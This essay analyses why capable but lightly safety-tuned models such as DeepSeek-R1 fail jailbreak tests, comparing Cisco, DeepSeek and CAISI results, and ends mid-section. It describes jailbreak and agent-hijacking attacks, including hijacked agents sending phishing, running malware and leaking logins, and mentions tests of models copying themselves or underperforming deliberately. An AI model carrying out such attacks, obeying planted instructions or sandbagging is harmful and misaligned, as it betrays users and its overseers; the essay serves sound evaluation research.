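# Highly capable AI models with light safety tuning: what they show about capability and safety

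## Why capable models with little safety training are informative

A lightly tuned model is one whose developer appears to have put little work into safety tuning relative to the model's capability. Capability is how well a model performs useful tasks such as mathematics, coding and science, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Safety tuning is training, after the main training run, that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. Two examples of lightly tuned models are DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and the early versions of Grok, from the American company xAI. Both scored well on capability benchmarks but failed safety tests far more often than rivals of similar ability.

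Capable models with little safety training can help show whether capability itself makes a model harder to misuse. Comparisons among the leading companies leave this open, because their newer models are often both more capable and harder to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, charts developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Over that period, the success rate of one common kind of attack fell, though it stayed fairly high, while scores in mathematics, coding and science rose. More capable models may be better at recognizing tricks that fool weaker ones. Or the companies that can afford the most capable models may also spend the most on safety work, and capability itself may contribute little.

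In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues described the default assumption as a "rising tide that lifts all boats", meaning that safety properties improve as capability does. They worried that a company could then present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety work. They also collected intuitive arguments for and against the assumption. The arguments for it are that a truly intelligent system would not fall for a crude trick, and that coping with strange inputs is part of intelligence. The arguments against it are that resistance to poison does not make a person more intelligent, that humans still fall for optical illusions, and that attackers improve too. Ren and colleagues found neither set convincing and argued that only measurement could show whether safety improves with capability.

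### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text and other material, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge and takes most of the computing power. In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalises others. The reward can come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

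Safety tuning is part of post-training. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests. In adversarial training, they also write attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. This works imperfectly because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

Post-training is also a growing source of capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Much of the recent gain comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The same stage of development can therefore make a model better at mathematics, more reliable at refusing harmful requests, or both. A company can train a model extensively on mathematics and coding with hardly any safety tuning.

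Refusals trained into a model's weights are model-level safeguards. Most people use a system, which is a model plus the software around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. System-level safeguards are the filters and monitors in that software, which can block a harmful question before it reaches the model or a harmful answer before it reaches the user. A tester who sends prompts to a commercial service may be measuring both kinds of safeguard at once. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a tester can run the model alone and measure only its built-in refusals. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private.

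### What the tests count

The simplest safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses when asked directly, with no attempt to trick it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses 264 of these direct requests as the baseline for its tests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm.

A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises harmful requests, or that it also refuses many harmless ones. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), extra safety tuning made a small reasoning model refuse many more questions, both harmful and harmless. The test questions can also be flawed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined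 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answered it helpfully received a lower safety score.

The second score concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of harmful requests, for which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Maple and colleagues test only single-turn attacks, which consist of one message. A model could therefore do well on their benchmark and still fail against multi-turn attacks, which adapt over a conversation.

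An attack success rate (ASR) can measure the share of attacks that succeed or the share of harmful requests that ever succeed, and the two can differ greatly. If a request has a probability p of getting a forbidden answer on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 392, a number of tries that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a published comparison, that chance is 98%. For the same model and such requests, a tester who counts tries would report 1%, while one who counts requests that ever succeeded would report 98%. Two ASRs are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of tries and counted in the same way.

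Somebody, or more often another AI model, also has to judge whether each answer counts as a success. If the true success rate is a, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = (share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failures the judge mistakes for successes) × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models each give way to half of all attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one model the judge's errors are mostly false alarms, on the other mostly missed successes. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, a gap that comes entirely from the judge. Nor does a success mean that the attacker learned anything useful. As the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. (The institute, UK AISI for short, is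 a government body that tests advanced models.)

Refusing direct harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks are related but separate properties. Maple and colleagues compare them using a "Resilience Gap", which is the share of acceptable responses to direct requests minus the share when the same requests are put inside a jailbreak. Two models can refuse direct requests equally often and have very different gaps. A model that already answers most direct requests can have a small gap, because its share of acceptable responses is too low for a jailbreak to reduce it much.

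The third score applies to AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Agent hijacking means planting instructions in data that an agent reads, so that it works for the attacker instead of the user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, describes the usual method in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Testers give the agent a legitimate job in a simulated workplace, bank, travel service or messaging platform, and hide a malicious task in the material it has to read. The hijacking rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes the malicious task.

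An average hijacking rate over such tasks combines a harmless email to a stranger with the theft of a user's files. It also depends on the number of attempts. Across five malicious tasks, CAISI saw the average rate rise from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. The choice of attacks mattered even more. Against one model, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack written for that model worked 81% of the time. Partly for this reason, CAISI later turned to a public contest. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes that contest, in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models. A hijacking also counts only when the agent finishes the attacker's task, so an agent that is bad at tasks in general can look secure.

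All three scores measure how well a model resists misuse by people who want to cause harm, not whether the model has harmful aims of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use and loss of control as separate classes of risk, and the UK AI Security Institute has separate tests for loss of control, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers or deliberately underperform when tested. Whether a model refuses criminal requests does not show how it would do on those tests or whether it has any aims of its own.

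### Separating two factors that move together

If every highly capable model also had heavy safety tuning, test scores could not show whether capability or tuning caused the refusals. Separating the two requires a model that has one without the other. Nobody outside the leading companies can commission such a model from them, but some developers have released one.

This makes the case something like a natural experiment, a comparison in which one factor differs between cases without a researcher assigning it. For example, the Scottish government set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol in 2018, while England had no such policy, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*. They define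 the term broadly, to cover any event outside a researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. Other writers use it only for cases where the division is as good as random.

Lightly tuned models are natural experiments only under the broad definition, if at all. Each company chooses how much to spend on safety, and one that spends little may also differ from its rivals in budget, home country, release date or willingness to publish its weights. Any of these differences could be a confounder, a factor that influences two measured things and so makes them appear causally linked. *Natural Experiments*, a review of the method in public health, also warns that groups that receive an intervention often differ beforehand from those that do not. A single lightly tuned model is therefore weak evidence, but looking at several from dissimilar companies makes a shared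 confounder less likely.

The argument can also become circular. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so researchers may call a model lightly tuned because it failed a safety test. That failure then cannot count as evidence that light tuning causes failure. The evidence about tuning must come from another source, such as the developer's account of the model's training or a comparison of a finished model before and after someone adds safety tuning.

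### Four hypotheses

Four explanations of safety scores make different predictions about a capable, lightly tuned model.

| Scores follow | A capable, lightly tuned model should | Elsewhere one should find that |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | resist attacks about as well as equally capable rivals | more capable models score better, whoever builds them |
| Safety effort | fail more often than equally capable rivals | added safety tuning raises scores while capability stays the same |
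| Training method | score like other models with the same kind of training | reasoning training shifts scores even when safety effort does not change |
| Form of release | fail if its weights are open and hold up if they are closed | open-weight models trail closed ones of equal capability and safety effort |

The capability hypothesis has some experimental support. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models attack one another in more than 600 pairings and found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. On this view, a strong model's safety depends on how capable its attacker is. But the result would be misleading if the stronger targets had also received more safety tuning, because we again couldn't tell whether capability or tuning had protected them.

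Safety effort means the money, staff and time a developer puts into building, testing and maintaining safeguards, which depends on the developer's priorities. After two years of testing, the UK AI Security Institute judges that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on this effort, and that companies also choose which of their systems get the best defences. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences have not kept up, for instance when a weaker monitoring model cannot follow the conversation. The institute's testers are well placed to say how hard a system was to break, but it is harder for outsiders to know how much a company spent on protecting it.

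The training-method hypothesis depends largely on reasoning. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, without deliberating, while a reasoning model produces a chain of thought first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that developers can train a model to consult safety rules in its chain of thought, but that the chain of thought also creates new kinds of weakness. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning problems can lead a model to justify complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. It also found that a small amount of safety training restored most of the refusals, though it protected less well against a large and varied collection of jailbreaks. If so little training restores most refusals, a developer who leaves it out has made a choice, and this hypothesis starts to overlap with the one about effort.

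The form of release could matter because the developer of an open-weight model loses control of it. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off its filters and easily remove its trained refusals, and the developer cannot patch a weakness in copies that other people hold. Most of these effects arise after release, so they do not explain why an unmodified open-weight model would answer a harmful request on the day it came out. One possible reason is that a company that expects users to remove its safeguards may put less work into them. In that case, openness would affect the model's behavior by reducing the developer's safety effort. A lightly tuned closed model helps separate the two factors because it has low safety effort without open weights.

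## DeepSeek-R1 and the Cisco jailbreak test

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. In mathematics and coding it came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the model, reports that it solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.2% for o1. On 31 January 2025, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of how well R1 resisted misuse. Their attack got R1 to answer all 50 of the harmful requests they tried.

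The Cisco researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. According to Cisco, the team drew 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on them. They set the models to temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word each time, so that they could reproduce the results. Software checked for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

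### What HarmBench measures

Before *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), researchers who invented a new attack usually tested it in their own way. *HarmBench* counted at least nine different set-ups and found that results from different papers were essentially impossible to compare. Changing only the length of the target model's output could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* fixed that length and the other settings, and introduced a common set of requests.

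HarmBench contains 510 manually written requests for things that break the law or widely held norms. A GPT-4 summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI guided the choice of requests. Cisco drew its sample from the 400 text requests; the other 110 involve images. Of the text requests, 200 are short and standalone, 100 come with background material that makes them more specific than anything a search engine could answer, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. The full set covers seven kinds of harm: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm.

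Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of attack prompts that work. Cisco instead counted the share of requests for which its algorithm found a jailbreak. This share rises with the number of tries, which Cisco's post does not give. R1's 100% therefore means that the algorithm eventually found a jailbreak for every request, and R1 may have refused many times before that.

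### Six models and 50 prompts

Cisco published the rivals' scores in a chart, and some later reports got them wrong. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the six models and gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 26% for o1 and a range of 36% to 96% for the other four rivals. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* attributes the 36% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 96% for Llama 3.1 405B and assigns 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, correctly matches 86% to GPT-4o and 64% to Gemini, but presents both as the share of harmful prompts that the models blocked. That would give GPT-4o an ASR of 14%, well below the 26% that TechRadar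 reports as the lowest of all. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives Gemini's 64% as an ASR.

| Model | Developer | ASR | Successes in 50 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 | 49–77% |
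| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 | 15–40% |

The last column shows how much the choice of 50 prompts could have shifted each score by chance. For R1, the lower end is the true attack success rate p at which all 50 attacks would succeed only 2.5% of the time. Solving p⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 0.929, or about 93%. If a model's true rate were 96%, which was Llama 3.1 405B's score, all 50 attacks would succeed about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13). So the test is too small to show that R1 is more vulnerable than Llama 3.1 405B.

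The test can probably distinguish R1 from GPT-4o. If both models faced the same 50 prompts, GPT-4o blocked seven that R1 did not, and R1 blocked none that GPT-4o missed. If the two were equally vulnerable, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. R1's gaps with Gemini, Claude and o1-preview are too wide for chance to explain. However, the intervals account only for chance in which prompts were sampled. Mistakes in judging the answers, or a different attack, could move the scores further.

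The American models' attack success rates differ by up to 70 percentage points, and those of the two OpenAI models differ by 60. R1 was the worst of the six, but Llama, Meta's best-known large model, was about as easy to break, and GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models in the world, was not far behind. In its summary, Cisco said only that the other leading models showed "at least partial resistance", which for Llama meant resisting two requests out of 50.

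The scores do not follow capability either, at least in mathematics. On the competition problems that R1 and o1 solved almost 80% of the time, Guo and colleagues recorded 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Cisco's test gave ASRs of 100% for R1, 26% for o1-preview (an earlier version than the o1 in DeepSeek's comparison), 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 86% for GPT-4o. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but R1's result shows that strong mathematical reasoning does not by itself protect a model from jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues had already found, in a comparison of 33 models and defences, that resistance to attack did not depend on a model's size, although size is only a rough guide to capability.

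Cisco sells the kind of protection that it found R1 lacked. Its post recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails, which are filters from an outside supplier, and said that the test used a method similar to the one in Cisco's own product, AI Defense. This commercial interest may have influenced which result Cisco put first, but it is no reason to think the numbers are wrong. Outsiders could not repeat the test from the post because it left out the algorithm. CAISI, which does not sell guardrails, and DeepSeek itself both later found that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak.

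### DeepSeek's own safety tests

DeepSeek tested R1's safety for its expanded paper on the model, which also appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or a rejection, and people agreed with more than 95% of a sample of its labels. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of these direct requests. When DeepSeek combined the questions at random with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates, R1's unsafe rate rose to 85.9%. The next-worst model in this test was DeepSeek's V3, an ordinary chat model from December 2024, with an unsafe rate of 36.4%.

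Those scores are for the model alone. DeepSeek's own online service adds what the company calls a risk control system, which first compares each user message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to V3 with a set of written safety standards, and V3's output determines whether the service withdraws the answer. Guo and colleagues report scores with and without this system.

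| Measure | V3 alone | V3 with risk control | R1 alone | R1 with risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | 67.0 | 96.0 | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe answers to direct requests | 17.6% | 5.3% | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 85.9% | 4.3% |

With its filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than o1 (12.1%) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.2%), mostly because it rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts. It also rejected 27.3% of the direct requests, up from 5.6% without the filter. The jailbreak templates were fixed in advance, so an algorithm like Cisco's, which keeps searching for a prompt that works, might do better against the filter.

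DeepSeek concluded that R1's built-in safety is moderate and comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is fair for direct requests, since GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of them. But under jailbreaks GPT-4o's rate was only 30.4%, about a third of R1's. Filters may explain part of that difference, because DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever safeguards those companies had around them. V3 without risk control is a fairer comparison, and it also did far better than R1 alone.

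Copyright can explain only part of R1's poor HarmBench score, which DeepSeek attributes to R1 writing out song lyrics when asked. If DeepSeek used all 400 text requests, a score of 35 means about 260 unsafe answers. Only 100 of the requests concern copyright, so R1 failed at least 160 of the other 300, or 53%. DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's usual judge, a smaller model it found unreliable, with GPT-4o, so its scores are not directly comparable with other people's.

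R1's chain of thought is the other part of the explanation. When DeepSeek ignored the reasoning and judged only the final answer, R1's score rose from 35 to 58, much closer to V3's 67. So R1 often wrote something harmful while reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer. This is a weakness because users can read R1's reasoning, whereas OpenAI does not show users o1's raw chain of thought. Cisco did not say whether it counted harmful text in R1's reasoning as a successful jailbreak.

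### Damaged safeguards or missing ones

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, self-evaluation through chains of thought, and distillation. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. According to Cisco, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1, so it cannot have weakened R1 itself. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in a chain of thought, and o1-preview had the lowest ASR of the six models. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, had two of the highest. In *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco report, one version of Grok had a multi-turn ASR 45 points lower with reasoning switched on.

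The best evidence for Cisco's explanation is the difference between R1 and V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1's reasoning, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and suggested that reasoning training might be responsible. DeepSeek could have started with a reasonably safe chat model and weakened its refusals by training it on mathematics.

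DeepSeek, however, built R1 and V3 separately from the same pre-trained base, so R1 never had V3's finished safeguards to lose. It trained R1 from that base in several new rounds, reusing some of V3's example answers for tasks such as writing and translation. The two models had different amounts of reasoning training and may also have had different amounts of safety training, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. A reader made much the same point under Cisco's post, arguing that "compromised" was the wrong word for a model whose developer had probably put little emphasis on safety in the first place.

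DeepSeek did some work on R1's safety. According to Guo and colleagues, the company collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on a smaller set of 66,000 pairs of answers. The reinforcement learning included 12,000 questions about harmful subjects, and the safety reward model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answers.

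DeepSeek used its safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. It says it stopped at 400 steps because with longer training the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving. The roughly 800,000 example answers in the previous stage were mostly mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's breakdown of them has no separate category for safety. DeepSeek does not mention training against jailbreaks in its description of the safety reward or the final stage. These details support the description of R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* as a model that "has not undergone extensive safety training".

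Brief training on direct requests would also explain why R1 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o when DeepSeek asked for harmful things directly, but failed far more often when the same requests came inside a jailbreak. On balance, a shortage of safety training explains more of the evidence than damage from reasoning training does, though reasoning gave R1 an extra place to write harmful text and may have weakened its safety in other ways. Retraining R1 with more safety examples is a better test, and several groups have since tried it.

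Distillation may still have affected the smaller models. Wu, Li and Ni (2025), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's on HarmBench, using seven kinds of prompting, from direct requests to automated attacks. The five DeepSeek models they tested were all distilled, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the results do not apply to R1 itself. They took the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from Mazeika and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those models.

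The distilled models answered 34% to 42% of direct requests, compared with 21% and 10% for two versions of GPT-4. Human-written jailbreaks worked on the distilled models 31% to 41% of the time, and on the GPT-4 versions 12% and 3% of the time. But against two of the automated attacks, the distilled models did about as well as GPT-4. (For one of these attacks, the paper's text gives rates below 1%, while its table gives 37% to 53%. I have used the table.) The larger distilled models were no safer than the smallest, and were slightly worse against most attacks.

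Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to the "mixture of experts" architecture of DeepSeek's large models, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. They argue that some of those parts received too little safety training. This explanation cannot be right for the distilled models they tested, because DeepSeek made those by further training Qwen and Llama models that do not use a mixture of experts. Comparing the distilled models with the same Qwen and Llama models before distillation would have been more useful, because it could have shown whether imitating R1 had made them less safe.

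### The case for releasing R1 as it was

Several readers of Cisco's post thought the test unfair. One wrote that R1 was an open research model that DeepSeek had not intended for commercial deployment. Others said that filters are easy to add, and that some developers prefer a model with fewer restrictions because they can then set their own. On this view, a low score for the model alone is no cause for alarm, because the model is only one part of a finished product.

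The point about filters has some merit. DeepSeek's own figures show how much a fairly simple filter can help, and the company advises anyone running R1 as a service to add a similar one. But R1 was more than a research model. DeepSeek offered it to the public through its own service and released the weights under the MIT License, which allows commercial use. Amazon's cloud platform soon offered it too. People who download the weights get no filter, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to add one.

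DeepSeek did restrict the model's answers on some subjects. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, noted that Chinese rules require AI services to respect "core socialist values". Dyos also noted that DeepSeek's chatbot steered users away from questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, although slightly rewording a question could get round this. The company evidently put effort into the restrictions its government demanded.

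If the readers are right that DeepSeek left most of the safeguards to others, R1's score reflects where DeepSeek chose to spend effort and is little evidence of how well a model of its ability could have scored. Releasing the model with open weights may have influenced that choice. The two open-weight models in Cisco's test, R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, had the highest attack success rates, although GPT-4o, a closed model, came close to Llama.

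## US government tests of DeepSeek and the later DeepSeek models

R1's poor result in the Cisco test could have come from too little safety training or from something about open-weight models in general. A US government evaluation from September 2025 helps separate these explanations because it included an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and V3.1 from August 2025) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic).

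### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

CAISI found the DeepSeek models much easier to misuse than the US reference models. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, while the US models answered 8%. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models with public jailbreaks and 5% to 12% for the American ones. The gap is about the same size, but since 94% falls just outside the range for DeepSeek, Ticong's figures probably come from different requests or a different scoring method.

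The announcement gives neither the number of requests nor a rate for direct requests. The missing sample size hardly matters because the gap is so wide. With only 30 requests per model, 28 successes would give an exact 95% interval of 78–99%, and two successes would give 1–22%. CAISI used a set of 30 malicious hacking requests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model.

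The lack of a rate for direct requests matters more. Without it, the 94% figure could describe a model that refused almost all harmful requests until someone jailbroke it, or one that already answered most of them. In DeepSeek's own tests of the original R1, unsafe answers rose from 25% on direct requests to 86% under jailbreaks, which suggests something in between.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The ratio does not show how often agents were hijacked, but since no rate can exceed 100%, the average for the US models must have been at most about 8% (100/12).

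At least one result was much lower than the jailbreak scores. Ticong reports that R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. DeepSeek's models were worse than GPT-5 and Opus 4 at software engineering, so if some agents failed to finish the attacker's task because they lacked the skill, that probably made DeepSeek's models look safer than they were.

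### An open-weight model with better refusals

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is a reasoning model with open weights, like R1-0528. The two are also close in capability, as shown by scores CAISI published later that year. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, and the bottom row is a simple average.

| Benchmark | Subject | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
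| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 77.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 82.3 |
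| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 |
| Average | | 55.6 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 65.5 |

NIST's announcement gives only an average jailbreak score for the American models, but that average limits how high gpt-oss's score could have been. If all four American models took part in the test and counted equally, their rates add up to 4 × 8% = 32%. So gpt-oss answered at most about 32% of the requests, and would have reached that only if the other three models refused every one. Ticong's range would put the maximum at 12%. Both limits assume that gpt-oss was among the reference models in this test, and both are far below DeepSeek's 94%. The same calculation isn't possible for the hijacking test, where the announcement compares DeepSeek with "frontier" American models, which may not include gpt-oss.

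Of the four hypotheses, safety effort is the one left to explain the gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models, though OpenAI and DeepSeek also differ in budget, staff and experience. Gpt-oss has open weights and reasoning training too, so neither by itself makes a model give in to a common jailbreak. Capability doesn't explain the gap, because R1-0528 and gpt-oss were about equally capable. Release date doesn't explain it either, because gpt-oss came out a few months after R1-0528 but in the same month as V3.1, which did no better than R1-0528.

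CAISI's result applies only to an unmodified gpt-oss facing attacks already in circulation. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models, called the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gave no figures. His claim and CAISI's result could both be true if OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist well-known jailbreaks but left it open to new ones. CAISI's earlier work on agents found that an attack written for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing attacks.

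### CAISI's mandate and its critics

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI's job also included looking for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of US adversaries. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported that the findings could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI, however, called its results preliminary and said that including a model did not amount to endorsing it, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

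Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI does not follow from the jailbreak scores. In Cisco's test, the American model Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of harmful requests, almost as many as R1. If CAISI had used Llama as one of its reference models, the contrast between the two countries' models might have been much smaller.

Hartford makes a similar complaint in his essay, calling the evaluation a political "hit piece". He objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, as well as older American models. He also argues that outsiders cannot check results from CAISI's private benchmarks. CAISI did test one open American model, gpt-oss, which Hartford mentions elsewhere in the essay, but one model is a small sample. His objection to private benchmarks also has some merit, although keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them.

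Although Hartford is one of the evaluation's harshest critics, he accepts its main safety finding, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak. He calls this a "resource issue" and says that DeepSeek spent less on safety training. He cites no spending figures, so this is an informed opinion, not independent evidence of low safety effort.

CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's weights on its own machines and did not use DeepSeek's online service. Hartford accuses NIST of blurring the two, since sending private data to servers in China is a risk of the service and not of a downloaded copy. A safety score for the weights alone can also be a poor guide to what users of the service would get, because the service has a filter. The tests in *DeepSeek-R1* showed how much that filter reduced unsafe answers.

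CAISI acknowledged this problem in its GLM-5.2 report, warning that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. In its security and safeguards tests, it left system-level safeguards on for the American models and added none to the Chinese ones. This matches how people would normally use each model, but filters may account for part of any gap. If CAISI used a similar arrangement in 2025, the same applies to the scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4. It applies much less to gpt-oss, which people can also run without a filter, so gpt-oss is the fairest comparison with DeepSeek.

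There is little sign that CAISI's mandate distorted its jailbreak results, which are close to DeepSeek's own figure for R1. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1 for similar performance. The mandate's influence is easier to see in which models CAISI compared and how the government presented the results.

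Concerns about CAISI's independence have since grown. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described reports in June that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models, although its GLM-5.2 report still came out in July. The centre now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its duties. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These events came too late to affect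 the 2025 evaluation, but they make the public less likely to see similar tests of newer models.

### Direct refusals and jailbreaks in V4 Pro

DeepSeek's models became much more capable after R1. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. V4 Pro solved 74% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 25% for R1. It scored 97% on the OTIS-AIME mathematics test, where R1 had scored 58%.

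To combine many benchmarks into one measure, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

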